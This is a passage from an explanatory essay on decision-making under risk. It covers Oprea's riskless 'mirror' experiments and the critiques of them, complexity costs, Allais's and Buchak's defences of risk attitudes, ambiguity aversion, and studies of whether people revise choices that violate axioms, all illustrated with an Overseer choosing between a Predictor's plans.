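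Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford applied similar reasoning to sums of money. People tell 10 from 20 more easily than 110 from 120, which suggests that they judge quantities more by ratio than by difference. Suppose someone chooses between $10 for certain and an even chance of $22. The gamble is worth $11 on average, and the prize is 2.2 times the sure sum. If noise leads her to shrink the logarithm of that ratio by a fifth, the prize seems only 1.88 times as large. She would accept the gamble only if the prize seemed at least twice the sure sum, so she takes the $10 and looks averse to risk. Oprea lists their experiments among several that link odd patterns in risky choice directly to noisy perception. More recently, *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) traced prospect theory's weighting curve to the same kind of inference.

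Distorting the numbers can even be the best response to noise. In the example with a blur of 0.3, using the raw impression gives an average squared error of 0.09, and moving halfway to the middle cuts that to 0.045. In 2021 Keno Juechems and colleagues showed that distortion can help with choices as well as estimates. If a person's calculations are unavoidably noisy, distorting value and probability much as people do comes close to earning the most reward. In two experiments they changed which distortion would earn the most reward, and the participants adapted.

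The argument applies to the average problem a person meets. An Overseer whose expectations come from everyday probabilities may move every estimate in a table of rare disasters in the wrong direction. If people adapt as Juechems and colleagues found, reviewing many plans with risks near 0.01 might lower the value she falls back on.

### Noise that looks like bias

People can produce the same pattern without making any sensible adjustment. A simple explanation, which Oprea credits to the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, is that a valuation can't lie outside the range of the prizes. Suppose someone valuing a 10% chance of $25 misses the expected value of $2.50 by $5, equally often in each direction. She answers $7.50 when she misses upwards, but 0 when she misses downwards, because she can't answer −$2.50. Her average answer is $3.75, which makes her look fond of long shots. For a 90% chance, the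 same errors give $17.50 and $25, the most she can answer, so her average of $21.25 is below the expected value of $22.50.

Noise can also make choices between options misleading. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) considers people whose preferences fluctuate and who also make slips when they respond. It finds that the two kinds of noise together can make people who maximise expected value look systematically cautious or reckless, and that people who maximise expected utility can appear to be weighting probabilities. So a researcher can't infer a group's preferences from the majority's choice, and a model that leaves out either kind of noise can lead to wrong conclusions about those preferences.

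Researchers had disagreed for years about whether people with higher cognitive ability are less averse to risk. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found no credible relationship overall. The correlation in each study depended on how often the gamble was the better choice for someone indifferent to risk. If it is better in eight questions out of ten, a person who clicks at random will take it in about five and look cautious. If it is better in only two, the same clicking looks reckless. Researchers had picked up differences in how often people erred and interpreted them as differences in how much people liked risk.

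An institution that tested its Overseers could make the same mistake. If most of the plans in the test were like Plan B, where the gamble has the higher expected value, the institution would rate its most careless Overseers as the most cautious.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

Oprea tested the complexity view by removing the risk from the problem. If the odd valuations come from people's attitudes to risk, they should disappear when there is no risk.

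Oprea described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes containing money. In one, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. The computer would open a box at random and pay the participant its contents, so she had a 90% chance of $25. He then showed the same participants the same boxes with a different payment rule. The computer would open every box and pay one hundredth of the total, which guaranteed $22.50. He called this version a deterministic mirror. Anyone who valued it at more or less than $22.50 was making a mistake that could cost her money, however she felt about risk.

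The main version of the experiment had 184 online participants, who valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors in random order. Ten of the lotteries offered a chance of winning or losing $25, with probabilities from 0.10 to 0.90. To value each one, participants went down a list of sure amounts that rose by a dollar a row and marked where they began to prefer the sure amount. The other two lotteries tested loss aversion. Each combined an even chance of losing a fixed amount, $10 in one and $15 in the other, with an even chance of winning a prize, and participants indicated how large the prize had to be before they would accept. One participant in five received real money for one of their choices, on top of a flat $6.

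People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued the set with 10 winning boxes and undervalued the set with 90, and they did the reverse with losses. Oprea calculated that the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. In each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a participant's two valuations was zero.

Loss aversion also appeared in the mirrors, at about 80% of its strength in the lotteries. This is strange because a mirror that combines 50 boxes of $16 with 50 boxes of −$10 pays a guaranteed $3, so a participant who refused it because of the −$10 boxes was turning down free money.

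The people who distorted the mirrors most also tended to distort the lotteries most. The correlation was 0.68 for the overall size of their deviations from expected value and 0.62 for deviations in the direction prospect theory predicts. If the prospect theory pattern came from attitudes to risk alone, people would show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. Most (59%) showed it at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries. The pattern was also stronger in people who decided quickly, answered repeated questions inconsistently or doubted that they had chosen well.

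Oprea ran several further versions of the experiment. In one, 113 university students had more training and five times the incentives. The fourfold pattern shrank in both kinds of task, and was now 82% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, while loss aversion was 54% as strong. Attention and skill seem to reduce the errors, and the remaining distortions seem more specific to risk. In another, 100 people gave their valuations through a different payment procedure instead of the list, which changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk had.

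### The dispute over the mirrors

A few months after the article came out, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) reanalysed the data in a comment and argued that the design had confused people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about an example lottery before they valued the lotteries, and about an example mirror before they valued the mirrors. Across the two sets, 75% got at least one question wrong. The median participant among the remaining 25% valued the mirrors at expected value and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

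Many of the valuations also made little sense. Uri Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. This violates first-order stochastic dominance, as does choosing Plan C over Plan B. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the rate was 12.4%, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies he compared.

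Simonsohn suggested two ways confusion could produce Oprea's results. Some participants may have taken the mirrors for lotteries and applied their usual attitudes to risk. Others may have answered at random. Random answers tend to fall near the middle of the list, which is too high for an unlikely prize and too low for a likely one, so they resemble the pattern that prospect theory predicts.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) replied that the critics' result came from their use of medians. The average mirror valuation among the error-free participants still differed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong as before. Both results can hold in the same data. Suppose 100 people value the mirror that pays $2.50, and 55 answer $2.50, 34 answer $10 and 11 answer $1. The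 median is exactly correct, but the average is $4.89. About three-quarters of the mistakes are too high, which is close to the share of errors in Oprea's data that were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

The average better shows whether mistakes are systematic. But the median should matter more to an institution that hires an Overseer who understands her instructions. It suggests that she would probably value the mirrors correctly and still show the pattern when there was real risk.

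Oprea also argued that the questions were a poor measure of confusion, because he had written them to teach. Participants saw a correction after every wrong answer and couldn't move on until they had the right one. The error rate fell by more than half over the mirror questions. Only 12% of all errors were both on the last question and the kind someone would make by confusing mirrors with lotteries. So most participants were probably no longer mixing up the payment rules. His argument doesn't explain why so many preferred a 10% chance to a 90% chance. Oprea left that criticism for a fuller reply, but pointed out that a mirror experiment by Ferdinand Vieider had produced similar results with few such violations.

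Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, announced another critique, which attributed the mirror results mainly to random choices. The critique reported that 55% of participants valued 90 winning boxes below 10, far above Simonsohn's figure, so the exact rate is unclear. But it likewise found that people who avoided this mistake valued mirrors much closer to expected value.

The critics revised their comment in July 2025. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, summarised the new version, which attributed the correlation across people to noise as well. Someone who answers carelessly throughout will give middling answers to both kinds of task, and so appear to have the same bias in both. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepted that careless answers could have this effect, but said that they were exactly what he had designed the mirrors to measure. He argued that people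 take shortcuts because valuing a lottery is hard, and that random or middling answers are among those shortcuts.

This part of the dispute is partly about words, but there is also a factual disagreement over whether participants in earlier studies took such shortcuts as often as Oprea's did. If they didn't, his experiment provides little evidence about why they behaved as prospect theory predicts. The rate of dominance violations suggests that his participants' choices were unusually noisy.

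When a test offers only two options, random answers push the results towards fifty-fifty, which can distinguish them from the fourfold pattern. George Wu, one of the critics, ran such a test in *No smoke with mirrors*, with 30 choices between a single prize and a set of boxes with two prizes. According to Simonsohn, people took more risks on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the boxes formed a lottery, but showed no such difference with mirrors. The result didn't fit prospect theory perfectly, since only about half chose the lottery with a 10% chance. Oprea reports that Vieider, by contrast, had found nearly identical choices with mirrors and lotteries. The two experiments conflict, perhaps because of how participants understood the instructions.

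Oprea has good evidence that some people make errors that fit the pattern of prospect theory even when there is no risk, and that the same people tend to deviate in the same way when there is. His critics also have good evidence that the near-identical valuations of risky and riskless options depended heavily on participants who struggled with the task. Nobody has yet established how much of the usual pattern in choices under risk comes from error.

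Even a clear gap between lotteries and mirrors wouldn't settle that, because risk can make a problem harder to think about. Oprea cites an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa in which people bid too much for an item of uncertain value. When the researchers replaced the uncertain value with its average, the rate of overbidding fell by 20 percentage points. An Overseer who values every mirror correctly but still avoids Plan B might dislike risk, or she might struggle to work out how much she dislikes it. This argument is a reasonable defence of the complexity view, but it also makes the view hard to refute.

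In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), Peter Wakker, an economist who wrote a textbook on prospect theory, accepts that people can show the pattern without risk and expects better experiments to confirm it. But he denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the pattern was rational or confined to risk. They based the theory on general features of perception, such as the way people judge temperature by comparison with what they are used to. Wakker argues that if complexity produces probability weighting, it explains the weighting rather than replacing it.

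Oprea replied similarly to Simonsohn. He said that he was supporting a long-standing interpretation of prospect theory, that it describes mental shortcuts, against another, that it describes tastes. Oprea and Wakker still disagree about how to use the theory. Oprea thinks that policymakers should leave its distortions out when they work out what is good for people. Wakker wants to use the theory to estimate the distortions and subtract them from people's choices. Under Wakker's approach, the Overseer would correct for how much she overweights a 0.01 chance, although estimates of such weights depend on how they are measured.

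### Options with many outcomes

If difficulty causes the errors, a plan with more possible outcomes should be harder to judge. Oprea cites three studies in which adding outcomes to otherwise similar lotteries made people depart further from expected value. He also describes work by Enke and Cassidy Shubatt, who found that the features of lotteries that make people misjudge expected value also predict departures from it in people's choices.

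Two papers presented at the American Economic Association's session *Complexity and its Consequences* (2026) help explain why. Xavier Gabaix and Thomas Graeber argue that a decision becomes more complex as more components matter, and simpler when one or two dominate. In their experiments, greater complexity led to larger errors and made people respond less to changes in the problem. By this measure, a table of ten blackouts needn't be hard to judge if one of them accounts for nearly all the expected loss.

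In the other paper, Geoffroy de Clippel and colleagues found that people also undervalue options because they find them complex. Their reanalysis of Enke and Graeber's data showed that people who were less sure of their answers responded less to the probabilities and also valued lotteries less overall. An adjustment towards the middle doesn't predict the lower overall values, since it should raise the value of unlikely gains as much as it lowers the value of likely ones. The Overseer may therefore mark down a complicated plan even when her probability estimates are accurate.

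Theorists have begun to add this dislike to expected utility. In *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026), the value of an option p is

V(p) = E[u] − λC(p),

where E[u] is its expected utility, C(p) measures its complexity and λ is the chooser's dislike of complexity. (A negative λ would mean that she enjoys it.) Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, set out the conditions under which the cost depends only on the number of possible outcomes.

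That special case can produce the Allais pattern. In the first Allais choice, the certain $1 million has one outcome and the gamble has three, so the gamble gets a larger complexity penalty. In the second choice, both options have two outcomes, so the penalties cancel. Someone for whom the riskier option has slightly higher expected utility will therefore reject it in the first choice and take it in the second, without misjudging any probability. This supports the suggestion that people treat sure options differently because they are easier to evaluate.

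Suppose the Overseer values each plan at its expected value minus 2 points for every outcome after the first. Plan B has two outcomes, so she values it at 94 − 2 = 92 and prefers it to Plan A. If the Predictor splits the blackout into ten sizes with the same total probability and the same average loss, Plan B has eleven outcomes and she values it at 94 − 20 = 74. She now prefers Plan A because the report is more detailed. She would also turn down the plan with ten equally likely benefits from 80 to 89. Its average is 84.5, but she subtracts 18 for the nine extra outcomes and values it at 66.5, below Plan A's certain 80. This is plainly a mistake, since the plan can't do worse than Plan A.

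A longer list could also change her estimate of the danger. A person with no idea how to weigh eleven outcomes might start by giving each an equal share. If she moved every reported probability a twentieth of the way towards an equal share, she would treat the total chance of a blackout as about 0.055, compared with 0.0345 when the report listed only one kind of blackout. A Predictor could reduce both problems by grouping similar outcomes, but this would hide differences that might matter to her.

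The complexity view also suggests that the Overseer's errors should shrink if a machine does the arithmetic, but the evidence for this is weaker. Oprea ran a version with 4 boxes instead of 100, so that a 75% chance became three boxes out of four, and in some tasks he used prizes of $20 to make the sums even easier. The results barely changed. He concluded that people were avoiding the effort of thinking the problem through more than they were avoiding the multiplication. He also cites three studies, from 1969 to 2020, as evidence that showing people a lottery's expected value has little effect on how they value it.

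A mirror is worth exactly its expected value. If the Predictor printed Plan B's expected value, 94, next to the distribution, the Overseer would have less arithmetic to do, but she would still have to work out how much she minds a 1% chance of a blackout.

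## The view that some departures are reasonable attitudes to risk

An Overseer may have read the report and done the sums correctly, and still reject Plan B because she thinks a 1% chance of a blackout should get more than 1% of the weight in her decision. A prospect theorist would call this a distortion, and a supporter of the complexity view would look for a mistake in her reasoning. Some economists and philosophers think there may be nothing to correct, because they consider expected utility too narrow a standard of rational choice.

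### Allais's defence of his own pattern

Textbooks usually present the Allais problem as evidence about how people behave. Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person may behave, according to Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*. Apart from Milton Friedman, hardly anyone at the 1952 Paris conference seriously defended expected utility as a description of real choices. Paul Samuelson, one of its strongest supporters, gave up that claim and defended it only as a standard. Allais attacked the standard. (The problem isn't in the conference proceedings. He probably tried it on Savage in conversation there, and he published it in 1953.)

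Allais required only that a rational person rank her options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never choose a dominated option. The independence axiom doesn't follow from these requirements, and he gave two reasons for breaking it. One is that a prudent person may value a guarantee for its own sake. The first Allais choice offers her a guarantee and the second doesn't, so in the second she may as well try for the larger prize. The other reason is that chances can complement each other, which independence requires her to ignore. Eleven chances in 100 of winning $1 million complete a guarantee if the other 89 also pay $1 million, but they are just a long shot if the other 89 pay nothing.

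In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), Allais complained that expected utility leaves out how the psychological values of the outcomes spread around their average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), he proposed adding a term for riskiness that depends on the distribution's standard deviation and its skewness, or lopsidedness.

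A crude version of this idea shows its appeal and a danger. Suppose the Overseer scores each plan by subtracting a quarter of its standard deviation from its expected value. Plan B has an expected value of 94 and a standard deviation of about 60, so it scores about 94 − 15 = 79, and she chooses Plan A. But she would also refuse a free ticket with a 5% chance of winning 10, because its expected value is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 2.2, which puts its score slightly below zero. Refusing a ticket that can't leave her worse off violates dominance, which Allais himself considered a requirement of reason.

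Allais also defended more extreme caution. Clark, in *Allais Paradox*, describes a man who prefers a virtual certainty of £2 million to a one-in-a-billion chance of a quintillion pounds, although the gamble has an expected value of £1 billion. Allais asked who could call the man irrational for refusing near-certain ruin. He added that prudent people begin by setting a maximum loss. That rule seems too blunt for an Overseer to apply strictly. If she set her limit at 400, she would have to reject Plan B even if the chance of a blackout were one in a billion.

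In *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des postulats et axiomes de l'école américaine*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1959) agreed that a list of axioms can't define rationality, just as rules of inference don't define what makes an argument valid. But he wasn't persuaded by Allais's examples, which he thought got their appeal from special psychological circumstances. He also thought Allais's three requirements would weaken a theory that needed strengthening. Savage's axioms already allow beliefs that seem plainly unreasonable, because they put few limits on how people use evidence.

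Mongin distinguishes two conclusions Allais might have drawn. The weaker is that a rational person may break independence, and the stronger is that in some situations she must. Mongin thinks the reasons Allais gave for the choices support only the weaker one, since consistency neither requires nor forbids a special concern for guarantees. To support the stronger one, Allais proposed to study the choices of people whom everyone accepts as rational. In 1952 he surveyed about a hundred people trained in probability, and he later reported that no set of utilities could explain the answers of any subject he analysed. Critics mocked his assumption that economists and elite engineering students were the right people to ask.

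### How much weight should the worst case get?

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a fuller theory in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. She starts from the idea that people can be cautious for different reasons. For example, two coffee drinkers might both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares a great deal about getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to represent both preferences by assigning the second cup less value than the first, which is false of the drinker who would enjoy both cups equally. Buchak told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that the standard theory implies such a person is bad at working out her own utilities.

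In Buchak's theory, preferences combine three attitudes: how much a person values each outcome, how likely she thinks it is, and how much weight she gives to worse cases relative to better ones. Expected utility theorists let her decide for herself how bad a blackout is, and Buchak also lets her decide how much weight to give the worse cases.

Her rule is called risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with two outcomes, it is

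REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The chooser starts with what she is sure to get and adds the possible improvement, scaled by her risk function r. The function equals 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives less weight to improvements that she might not get. With more outcomes, she works upwards from the worst, multiplying each step by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

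Suppose the Overseer takes the figures for Plan B at face value, so that the utility of each outcome equals its amount. The plan's worst outcome is −500 and the improvement is 600, so

REU(B) = −500 + r(0.99) × 600.

The table shows the result when r(p) is p raised to different powers. The last column gives the value she would place on an even chance of 100 or nothing.

| Exponent | r(0.99) | Value of Plan B | Choice | Even chance of 100 |
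|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 94.0 | B | 50 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 88.1 | B | 25 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 82.2 | B | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 76.4 | A | 6.3 |

The switch comes at an exponent of about 3.4. An Overseer with that exponent would be extremely cautious, accepting less than 10 in place of an even chance of 100. If she finds this absurd, a power of p doesn't explain why she rejects Plan B, but another curve might. Her risk function could follow 0.97p up to a probability of 0.99 and then climb steeply to 1. She would then value Plan B at about 76 and the even chance at 48.5. She would be cautious mainly about giving up something certain, which is close to the attitude Allais described.

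The rule also permits the Allais choices. With r(p) = p² and the utility of nothing set at 0, a chooser can consistently make both if the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million.

Buchak's theory uses rank-dependent weights, as cumulative prospect theory does, but it doesn't treat gains and losses differently. It therefore can't justify a choice that changes when someone redescribes the same distribution. If the Predictor reports both plans as departures from a target of 100, every reported outcome falls by 100 and so does each plan's score. With an exponent of 4, Plan A scores −20 and Plan B scores −23.6, so A is still ahead by 3.6. An Overseer who switches to Plan B makes a mistake by Buchak's standard as well as by the usual one. She could defend the switch only if the target changed the outcomes themselves, for example because missing it brought a fine.

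Buchak's theory does not require caution either. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is enough to make preferences rational. Two Overseers could therefore agree about the probabilities and about how bad a blackout would be, choose different plans, and both be rational. The institution would then have to decide whose attitude to risk should count.

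### Paying to avoid an inspection

Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* answers many objections. According to its review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, all but one involve the charge that such attitudes to risk are inconsistent. The charge is strongest when one decision follows another.

Take the Overseer with an exponent of 4, who prefers Plan A. Before she decides, an engineer offers her a free inspection. It is equally likely to bring good news, which lowers the chance of a blackout to 0.008, or bad news, which raises it to 0.012. After good news she would value Plan B at 81.0 and choose it. After bad news she would value it at 71.7 and choose Plan A. If she accepts the inspection, she therefore faces a 0.496 chance of 100, a 0.5 chance of 80 and a 0.004 chance of losing 500. By her own rule, this is worth

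−500 + 0.996⁴ × 580 + 0.496⁴ × 20 = 72.0.

She can have 80 by choosing Plan A now, so she would give up as much as 8 to avoid the inspection. Someone who maximises expected utility would never give up anything to avoid free information, because they can expect to do at least as well with it as without it.

The cautious Overseer does value some information. An inspection that showed for certain whether Plan B would cause a blackout would be worth about 19 to her, because she could choose Plan B whenever it was safe. She avoids the weaker inspection because, after good news, she would take a gamble that she currently thinks unwise.

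The philosopher Rachael Briggs strengthened the objection by adding a small payment. Suppose the engineer offers to pay the Overseer 1 if she accepts the inspection. She could take the money and then choose Plan A whatever the news, which would give her 81 for certain. But she expects to choose Plan B after good news, so she refuses the offer and gets 80.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that the answer depends on how a person treats her own future choices. A "resolute" chooser adopts a whole course of action and sticks to it, so she would take the money and then Plan A. A "sophisticated" chooser treats her later choices as already fixed by the preferences she will have then. She can't get the certain 81, because there is no moment at which she can choose it. Buchak compares her earlier and later selves to two people who each act sensibly but reach a result that both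 like less than another, which is unfortunate but doesn't make either of them irrational. She concedes that a defender of her theory can't accept both sophisticated choice and the claim that a person must never make a sequence of choices worse than another she could have carried out.

This position is more awkward for an Overseer than for a private gambler. Buchak's comparison fits, because the person who orders an inspection and the person who approves the plan may be different people. An institution could also make itself resolute by writing a rule, but here the rule would require the Overseer to ignore good news from an inspection. An institution whose job is to check plans would find that hard to defend.

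Briggs also complained that Buchak's theory makes decisions harder to simplify, because the value of one part of a plan can depend on the rest. Buchak showed that the Overseer can still simplify by considering two groups of outcomes separately if nothing in one group is better than anything in the other. For example, she could assess all the blackouts together and then all the benefits, but not winter and summer separately if either season might bring a blackout or a benefit.

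### One plan or a hundred

Now suppose the same Overseer will face 100 choices between Plan A and Plan B, and the blackouts are independent of each other. Choosing Plan A every time gives a total of 8,000. Choosing Plan B every time gives 9,400 on average, with less than a 2% chance of more than three blackouts. Under her own rule, applied to the total, this policy is worth about 8,765. She should therefore choose Plan B every time if she considers the series as a whole, although she rejects it whenever she considers a single choice by itself.

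The wider view is hard to dismiss as optional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists define an outcome to include everything about the person's situation that matters to her, and the results of her other decisions would normally matter. Buchak can accept the change of verdict, because she holds that part of a gamble has no fixed value apart from the whole. But then her theory supports Plan A mainly when the decision is rare, or when the same fault could cause many blackouts at once.

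Philosophers also dispute how well the theory handles the Allais choices, which inspired it. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg challenged its treatment of these choices, and Buchak gave two replies in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). Thoma and Weisberg's *No escape from Allais* (2019) then raised technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

### Is a third attitude necessary?

An expected utility theorist might say that a risk function adds nothing, because expected utility theory already explains why the Overseer who values a blackout at −3,000 chooses Plan A.

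The shape of a person's utility function can explain that single choice, but it has difficulty explaining moderate caution about small sums. Suppose a person would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, an extra dollar must be worth at least an eleventh less to her each time her wealth rises by $210. These reductions compound, so once she is $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about a hundredth as much. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that she must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as strong evidence that the shape of the utility function can't fully explain plausible levels of caution.

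A risk function avoids this result. Someone who values money at face value and has r(p) = p² would reject the small gamble, but would accept a possible loss of $1,000 if the possible gain were more than $3,000.

The two explanations of Plan A also predict different choices in gambles that don't involve blackouts. An Overseer who dreads blackouts but otherwise maximises expected value would pay up to 50 for an even chance of 100 or nothing, while one whose exponent is 4 would pay up to about 6. An institution could therefore learn something about why an Overseer rejects Plan B by asking what she would pay for such a gamble.

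Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, argued that expected utility can absorb Buchak's theory by letting the value of an outcome depend on the gamble in which it occurs. With an exponent of 4, the Overseer acts as if Plan B's benefit were worth 97 and its blackout −1,970, since

0.99 × 97.0 − 0.01 × 1,970 = 76.4.

But if the chance of the same blackout were one half, this method would value it at only −938. Buchak objects that such numbers mix up how much a person values an outcome with how much weight she gives to its place in the gamble. In Pettigrew's own example, the best outcome gets the lowest number. If an institution recorded −1,970 as the Overseer's valuation of a blackout and applied it to other plans, it would misjudge what the Overseer wanted.

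Pettigrew also argues that weighting probabilities for risk makes a person's valuations less accurate. With r(p) = p², a person assigns a value of 25 to a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and the same value to a bet that pays 100 if it lands tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors of these two values add up to 6,250. They would add up to 5,000 if she valued each bet at 50, as expected utility implies. Buchak replies that decision theory is for ranking actions and needn't estimate how they will turn out. She concedes that her theory can't treat people as trying to estimate the value of their options accurately. An Overseer's figure of 76 for Plan B therefore shows how she ranks the plan and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

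### When the probabilities are doubtful

So far we have assumed that the Predictor's 0.01 is correct. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which people don't know the probabilities, and their usual answers again break the rules of expected utility.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. But they also prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow. No probabilities can explain both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black is more likely than red, because both bets win on yellow.

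People seem to prefer bets with known chances, which economists call ambiguity aversion, and this preference can look sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who can bet on tennis matches. She knows the players in one match are evenly matched, and she knows nothing about the players in another. She should give each player an even chance in both matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first.

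One way to allow for this is to give her a range of probabilities and let her judge each option by its lowest expected utility within the range. In the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is worth 1/3 of the prize, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 of the prize, while a bet on red or yellow could be worth as little as 1/3. The rule therefore recommends both popular choices.

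The Overseer could treat the Predictor's report in the same way. Suppose she thinks, based on the Predictor's record, that the true chance of a blackout could be anything from 0.002 to 0.04. If she takes the figures at face value, Plan B's expected value is 98.8 if the chance is 0.002 and 76 if it is 0.04. She judges Plan B by the lower value and chooses Plan A.

Judging by the worst case alone may be too pessimistic. Ellsberg considered a rule that averages the worst case with the person's best estimate, weighted by her confidence in that estimate. If her best estimate is the reported 0.01 and her confidence is c, she values Plan B at

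94c + 76(1 − c) = 76 + 18c.

This exceeds 80 whenever c is above about 0.22, so she would reject the plan only if she had very little confidence in the Predictor.

These rules depend heavily on the range. The two plans break even if the chance of a blackout is 1 in 30, so an Overseer who looks only at the worst case will reject Plan B unless she can rule out a chance that high. She could rule it out at the usual 95% level of confidence if 89 similar plans with independent risks had gone ahead without a blackout. With a shorter record, she might reject plans that were safe. Critics of ambiguity aversion deny that thin evidence is a practical reason for caution. Such rules also face objections about sequences of choices.

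Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour the plan that looks safer, because the Predictor could be wrong about Plan A too. Suppose it may have missed a fault that would raise the chance of losing 500 by up to 0.03 under either plan. In the worst case, Plan A is then worth 0.97 × 80 − 0.03 × 500 = 62.6. Plan B is worth 76, so an Overseer who applied her doubts to both plans would choose B.

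## Whether people disown their departures when shown them

Suppose the Overseer prefers Plan A to Plan B when the grid project is sure to go ahead, but prefers Plan B to Plan A when a coin toss decides whether it does. A colleague shows her both choices and explains why they conflict. If the Overseer says she made a mistake and changes one of them, correcting that choice would have helped her get what she wants. If she understands the explanation and still keeps both choices, correcting either one would mean overruling her.

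If complexity causes the departures, people should withdraw many of them once someone makes the problem easier to see. If the departures express a reasonable attitude to risk, such as one that risk-weighted expected utility permits, people should stand by them. Prospect theory predicts neither response, because it describes only what people choose, not what they think of their choices afterwards. But anyone who wants to correct people's choices for the distortions it describes needs some reason to believe that those people would approve.

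The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that whether a choice is irrational should depend on how the person responds when shown which axiom it breaks. As *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea, someone who revises the choice considers her own earlier behaviour irrational, and someone who persists does not. By this standard, two Overseers could make the same pair of choices and only one of them would be irrational.

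### Putting the argument to people

Savage made the popular Allais choices when he first saw the problem. He changed his mind after imagining that the prizes depended on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: the sure $1 million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First choice: the gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| Second choice: 0.11 chance of $1 million | $1m | $1m | $0 |
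| Second choice: 0.10 chance of $5 million | $0 | $5m | $0 |

If the ticket is 12 or higher, the decision doesn't affect the prize in either choice. If it is 11 or lower, the first choice offers the same options as the second. Savage concluded that he should choose the same way both times. He kept the sure million, switched to the 0.11 chance of $1 million, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

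In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people the Allais and Ellsberg problems, then showed them arguments for and against what they had chosen. Few changed their answers. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse tested this again in 2024 and 2025 with much stronger designs. Their participants also often kept the choices that broke the axiom, according to Herweg and colleagues, and seemed to regard them as reasonable in the circumstances.

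In a study released in 2020, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball found people more willing to revise. They asked people how they would invest their retirement savings, presenting the same decision in several forms that expected utility treats as equivalent. When a person's answers conflicted, they pointed out the conflict, without naming an axiom, and let the person reconsider. Some conflicts were between a two-stage gamble and the same gamble with its probabilities already combined. In the grid example, one version would show the coin toss and the plan as separate steps, and the other would list only the combined probabilities. On average, people revised their answers towards what independence requires.

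These results may be compatible. Benjamin and colleagues showed people two versions of one problem, and most of us accept that rewording a problem shouldn't change the answer. The Allais choices offer different prizes with different probabilities, so a person has to accept a more debatable principle to see a conflict between them.

### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Someone who changes an answer after a researcher explains the mistake may only be deferring to an expert. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

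Participants saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. They could let the rule make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves, and their decision could affect what they earned. To find out whether people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C instead of A.

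About 85% of participants chose each axiom, and about 10% chose its opposite. They then made 33 choices between gambles that earlier studies had found likely to produce violations. Participants who had chosen an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't chosen it, a difference that could be due to chance.

At the end of their experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their gambles conflicted with the rules they had chosen. Participants could change the gambles, give up the rule, do both or change nothing. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and changed nothing in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

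The total conceals large differences between the rules.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed gambles | Gave up rule | Left conflict |
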